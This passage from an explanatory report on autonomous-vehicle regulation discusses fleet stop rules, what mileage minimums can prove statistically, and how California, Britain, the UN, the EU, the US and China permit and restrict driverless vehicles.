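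The entries also put construction workers at risk. A car at freeway speed could hit several of them at once, and they gain little from fewer crashes elsewhere. Koopman and Widen object to shifting risk onto one group in this way, even when total harm falls. Waiting for a collision to learn how dangerous the entries were would have meant letting workers bear the harm.

The DMV's decision is easier to defend because it applied only to freeways. Waymo could keep operating on surface streets, where its crash record is strong, but not on freeways, where the evidence was weaker and the same problem had returned after a repair. Waymo could make a much stronger total-harm argument by counting its freeway miles and crashes separately and comparing them with those of human drivers on the same freeways. Even if the average were good, the company would need to show that it was not putting road workers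 at greater risk.

### Stop rules

Before a stage opens, a company and its regulator can agree on what will stop it. After an incident, the company has an interest in treating it as minor, and the regulator may be under public pressure to treat it as a disaster. A stop rule needs to specify what triggers a stop, what the stop covers, and what evidence is required to resume.

For frequent events, the trigger for stopping can be a count. Human drivers would have about five injury crashes over the distance that 50 cars drive in six months. Suppose the company with 50 cars agrees to stop at the seventh injury crash. Cars with half the human crash rate would reach seven about 1 percent of the time, while cars with three times the human rate would do so 99 percent of the time, typically after about three months. Cars that exactly match human drivers would have a 22 percent chance of an unnecessary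 stop. The company could reduce that chance by choosing a higher number, but it would then take longer to detect cars that crash more often than human drivers.

Counting events is too slow when they are rare and severe, so the rule also needs triggers based on what happened in a single event. The table gives examples for the same company.

| Trigger | Scope | Evidence needed to resume |
|---|---|---|
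| Seventh injury crash in six months, regardless of fault | All driverless service | A review of every crash and a revised forecast that meets the original target |
| A car worsens an injury after a collision | All cars with that software | The cause, a tested repair, and a search for related faults |
| A car enters a closed road with workers present | All roads of that type | At least 3,000 supervised encounters with closures, at many sites, without an entry |
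| The company withholds or misreports safety data | All driverless service | An independent check of the company's records and reporting |

If a vehicle encounters 3,000 closures without entering one, the classical bound supports a limit of one entry per 1,000 closures. The encounters have to include closed ramps, cones between lanes and other layouts, because a repair for one layout may not work for another. Necessary takeovers again count as failures. If the company changes the software in response, it has to restart the count or argue that the change could not have made the earlier encounters irrelevant.

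The scope of a pause in service should match what the cars have in common. A fault in shared software can affect every city at once, so Waymo had good reason to pause freeway service outside California as well. A pause much broader than the fault takes useful cars off the road, while a narrower one relies on the company knowing exactly where the fault could appear.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can already keep AVs out of an area during a public safety incident. If a car violates this, the company's permit can be restricted or suspended, depending on the circumstances.

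A rule that stops the fleet after every reported near miss gives employees a reason to define near misses narrowly or not to look for them. The company should therefore lose less by reporting a near miss promptly than by concealing one. It also helps if the people who decide when to resume driving do not answer to those who lose money while the cars are parked.

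## How regulators grant permission in stages

A company can set its own stages and stop rules, but in most places it also needs official permission before it removes the safety driver. California sets a minimum number of test miles and asks for a safety case. Britain, the EU and the new UN rules rely mainly on an assessor's judgment of the company's evidence. The US federal government lets companies certify their own vehicles and intervenes when something goes wrong.

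### California's three permits

Under California's current rules, which date from April 28, 2026, a company must obtain three permits in order before it can run a driverless service.

The first permit allows testing with a safety driver. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must already have tested its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The safety driver must have held a license for three years, have no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years, and have completed the company's training.

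The training must match the driver's experience to the system's maturity, which is sensible because supervision can become harder as software improves. However, the company only has to send the DMV an outline and description of the course, and the training rules do not require it to measure how quickly its drivers react to a mistake.

The second permit allows testing without a safety driver. To apply, the company must have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, throughout the operational design domain it wants to use. Cars with a safety driver can go anywhere in the state, but driverless cars have to stay within that domain. The company can carry members of the public during both kinds of testing, though not for money.

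The third permit allows deployment and has no expiry date. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 autonomous miles, this time under the driverless testing permit. A driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles in total, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out. A company that wants to charge fares also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

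Vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which California used to bar, need 500,000 miles in each testing phase. Companies can drive up to 400,000 of those in other states. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that conditions there must be the same as California's or comparable, for example in speed, climate and road signs. Miles that meet this condition count in full, whereas an insurer using credibility theory would give them less weight because roads that look alike can still have different crash rates.

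The first truck permits came in the summer. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reported in August that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved to test heavy trucks. The Teamsters union is suing the DMV over the new rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

### What the mileage minimum proves

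The 50,000-mile requirement doesn't set a minimum standard for how the cars perform over those miles, so a company could have several crashes and still apply for deployment. When it applies, it has to report its crashes, hard braking and stranded cars from the past year, and the DMV judges whether the record is acceptable.

By the classical formula, 50,000 test miles without a mishap would show with 95 percent confidence only that mishaps happen less than about once per 16,700 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's data have an injury crash about once per 265,000 miles. A perfect test record therefore cannot rule out that the cars have injury crashes nearly 16 times as often as human drivers.

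The table applies the same formula to California's other minimums. It assumes that each test vehicle drives 1,000 miles a week.

| Requirement | Miles | Highest mishap rate compatible with a clean run | Time for ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle, each testing phase | 10,000 | 1 per 3,300 miles | 1 week |
| Car, change to a deployment permit | 25,000 | 1 per 8,300 miles | 2.5 weeks |
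| Car, each testing phase | 50,000 | 1 per 16,700 miles | 5 weeks |
| Heavy truck, change to a deployment permit | 250,000 | 1 per 83,000 miles | 6 months |
| Heavy truck, each testing phase | 500,000 | 1 per 167,000 miles | 1 year |

The 50,000-mile minimum exposes very poor systems. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, the test has a 99 percent chance of revealing at least one. It is much worse at separating good cars from mediocre ones. Cars that are as safe as human drivers have an 83 percent chance of finishing without an injury crash, compared with 57 percent for cars three times as dangerous.

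An assessor might start 90 percent sure that the cars have half the human rate of injury crashes, and see a 10 percent chance that they have three times that rate. A clean driverless phase raises the assessor's confidence from 90 to 93.5 percent. If the assessor starts with the same belief about serious and fatal crashes, confidence rises only to 90.2 percent.

The requirement to cover the whole domain may matter more than the total mileage, because it stops a company from collecting all its miles on one easy road. Rare conditions still get little testing. If roadworks make up 1 percent of the driving, only 500 of 50,000 miles pass through them.

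### The safety case and who judges it

Applications for all three permits must describe the company's safety case. The DMV lists fourteen topics for this description, a few of which apply only after the safety driver is removed. The topics include how the company searches for dangerous situations it does not yet know about, how remote staff help the cars, and how the company investigates incidents.

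The California DMV does not require a company to follow a particular safety standard. It reasoned that several recognized approaches exist and none covers everything, so each company should say which standards and methods it used. The company has to describe only how its evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence may be long and highly technical. The DMV can ask for more and can consult outside experts. Unless it does, its reviewers cannot check whether the simulations were realistic or whether dangerous events are missing from the logs.

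The California DMV dropped some of its planned requirements for keeping safety cases up to date. Its April 2025 draft defined a safety case as including safety performance indicators to track its claims, and required companies to submit a revised version within ten business days of certain material changes. Commenters objected that it was unclear which changes counted as "material" and that reporting them all would be a burden. The DMV removed the deadline, and the final definition does not mention the indicators. A company now has to describe its safety case when it submits an application or when the DMV asks.

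The DMV must approve a deployment application if the company has submitted everything required and the DMV is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules don't set a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk.

It is also hard to tell how closely the California DMV examines the argument. In 2025 the DMV wrote that it would evaluate whether the safety case was complete and promised a "robust review", but it also said its approach preserved self-certification, in which manufacturers vouch for their own products. The manufacturer has to certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the vehicles are safe, and it signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. That penalty discourages lying about test results, but a manufacturer can still honestly overestimate how safe its vehicles are.

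### Growing a fleet without new permission

A company with a deployment permit has to apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restriction, such as one on fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For most cars, each application requires an updated description of the safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles.

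The seven changes that require a new application do not include adding cars. A company could go from 50 cars to 4,000 on the same streets without asking permission, but it would need a new application and 25,000 miles to start running on Sundays. New software requires an application only if it makes one of the seven changes possible.

This is nearly the reverse of the bootstrapping argument, in which the past record has to justify the amount of future driving. For an assessor with 92 percent prior confidence and a target of a 95 percent chance of no mishap, 50,000 miles without a mishap support another 250,000. Fifty cars would drive those additional miles in five weeks, and 4,000 cars would drive them in about ten hours.

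California's approach is defensible because adding cars to the same streets should not change the crash rate per mile, whereas expanding to a freeway or a new city can. The DMV therefore reviews the changes that make old evidence less relevant. But the harm from an undetected fault still grows with the fleet. The DMV suggests that companies state their expected fleet size in the safety case, and it can order a smaller fleet later, but the rules require no decision on fleet size in between. Even for supervised testing, the basic fee covers ten vehicles, and each additional ten cost only $50.

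### What companies report and how California withdraws permission

Companies with a deployment permit have to send the DMV their federal crash reports. Every quarter, they also report how many miles each vehicle drove autonomously and each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an AV breaks a traffic law. The company has to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

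The mileage reports partly meet Teoh and colleagues' request for data from every company. If the DMV publishes the reports, outsiders could calculate California crash rates for Waymo's competitors as well as for Waymo.

The DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement reports. It concluded that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The industry also opposed expanding them. Companies now report takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. This excludes the harmless takeovers that troubled Zhao and colleagues, but it may also exclude some useful ones. For example, if a safety driver takes over because working software has misjudged a cyclist, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

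If the DMV is worried about a fleet, it can limit the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, or require a person in each car again. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone could be severely injured before an investigation is complete. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the DMV gave this reason for its November restriction. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, which was one of its reasons for suspending Cruise in 2023.

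The DMV may also choose to suspend vehicles immediately if their driving software is under an open federal recall. That possibility gives a company a reason to hesitate before declaring a defect.

If a company requests a hearing on an immediate restriction, the California DMV must hold one within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To end it, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no threshold for this evidence. By contrast, the stop rule for 50 cars required 3,000 supervised encounters with road closures, a number the company would know from the start.

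### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorizes a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, judged against the standard of a careful and competent driver. The Act sets no minimum mileage. Each authorized vehicle has a company that is responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys.

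The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The government can fine a company, order it to fix a problem, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorization. Separate inspectors can investigate an incident to learn from it, without deciding who was to blame.

The government plans to have the full system running in 2027. In the meantime, companies can use a passenger permit scheme that opened in spring 2026. A permit names the area and the vehicles, sets conditions, and lasts at most five years. These limits give officials a simple way to create a small stage, such as 50 cars in a few boroughs for one year. The permit exempts the service from taxi, private hire and bus law, but a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

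London's first service kept a driver in the car. Starting this way is legally easier because a licensed driver can carry paying passengers under ordinary private hire rules. The company can gather experience on London's streets before it has to persuade anyone that the car is safe without a driver.

### UN and EU rules

The new UN rules and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles use type approval, in which a national authority approves a type of vehicle before companies can sell it. The authority, or a technical body working for it, audits how the manufacturer manages safety, assesses the safety case, and tests the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious incidents.

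The audit examines whether the company can notice and fix problems, which tests of the car cannot show. Koopman and Wagner's approach depends on this ability after launch. However, countries in such a system accept each other's approvals, so one lenient authority can affect roads in many places. Governments still decide where driverless services may operate.

The EU regulation includes an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing a system to market. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is one death per 250 million miles, or a little over a third of the US rate. Demonstrating this rate from driving data alone would take about 750 million miles without a death. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is reasonable, so the figure serves as a goal for the safety case.

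The EU also began by approving these vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 of each type per year. This limit slows growth, but 1,500 robotaxis could still drive 78 million miles in their first year.

### US federal policy

No US federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. These standards do not cover how well software drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how AVs behave on the road. For now, states mostly decide whether AVs may drive on their roads, and many require much less than California does.

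The federal limit on fleet size applies only to vehicles that do not meet the equipment standards, for example because they have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 such vehicles per manufacturer each year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, proposed raising this to 90,000 and requiring safety cases for automated driving systems. The present limit has little to do with evidence of safe driving, since robotaxis that meet the equipment standards do not count toward it.

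### China's pilots

China introduces AVs through pilots that national ministries and cities approve. Under trial rules from 2021, a company can move from road tests to demonstration services after at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers of testing in the same area, with no traffic violations or at-fault crashes. Unlike California's minimum, this rule sets a performance standard, but the sample is tiny. Driving 1,000 kilometers without such an event shows only that these events happen less than about once per 330 kilometers.

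Cities relax supervision gradually. Beijing let companies move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. Officials can also control the size of a pilot by choosing how many vehicles to approve.

### How the systems compare

| System | Basis for permission | Limit on fleet size | Explicit probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Minimum mileage, then judgment of the record and safety case | None in advance; the DMV can cut a fleet later | None |
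| Britain | Judgment against a careful and competent driver | Possible as a permit condition | None |
| UN | Audit, safety case and tests | None | None |
| EU | Audit, safety case and tests | At first, 1,500 of each type per year | An indicative death rate |
| US federal | The manufacturer's own certification | 2,500 a year, only for vehicles exempt from equipment standards | None |
| China | A short clean test, then official approval | Through the number of vehicles approved | None |

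None of these systems requires Bayesian updating, and none has a formula for how much a clean record should allow a fleet to grow.

### Fixed thresholds or expert judgment

Under a fixed threshold, every company has to meet the same standard and knows what it is. The threshold also helps officials resist pressure, because they can point to the number when they refuse a popular company or approve an unpopular one. If the standard is a phrase like "unreasonable risk", one official might apply the 95 percent confidence test and another the expected-harm test, and nobody can see why they disagree if neither has to write down a figure.

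One argument for relying on expert judgment instead of a numerical target is the shortage of data, which was among Britain's reasons for rejecting such a target. A threshold of 50,000 miles proves little, and a new company could not meet one of 275 million. Companies can also meet a target without making their vehicles safer, by choosing quiet roads or applying soon after a lucky run. An expert reading the safety case may notice that the simulations include no overturned trucks, which a mileage count would not reveal.

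An expert's judgment is limited by the information they have, and most of that information comes from the company seeking approval. Regulators have also approved too few driverless systems to know how often their judgment is right.

Regulators could combine methods, using judgment to decide whether a driverless service may start and a numerical cap to limit its initial size. To set a cap like the earlier one of about 85 cars for six months, officials must agree on how much harm they would tolerate, which is easier than agreeing on how likely the cars are to be dangerous. The cap would delay a company with good cars by a few months. A company that already had 100 million driverless miles in other states could reasonably ask for a larger first stage.
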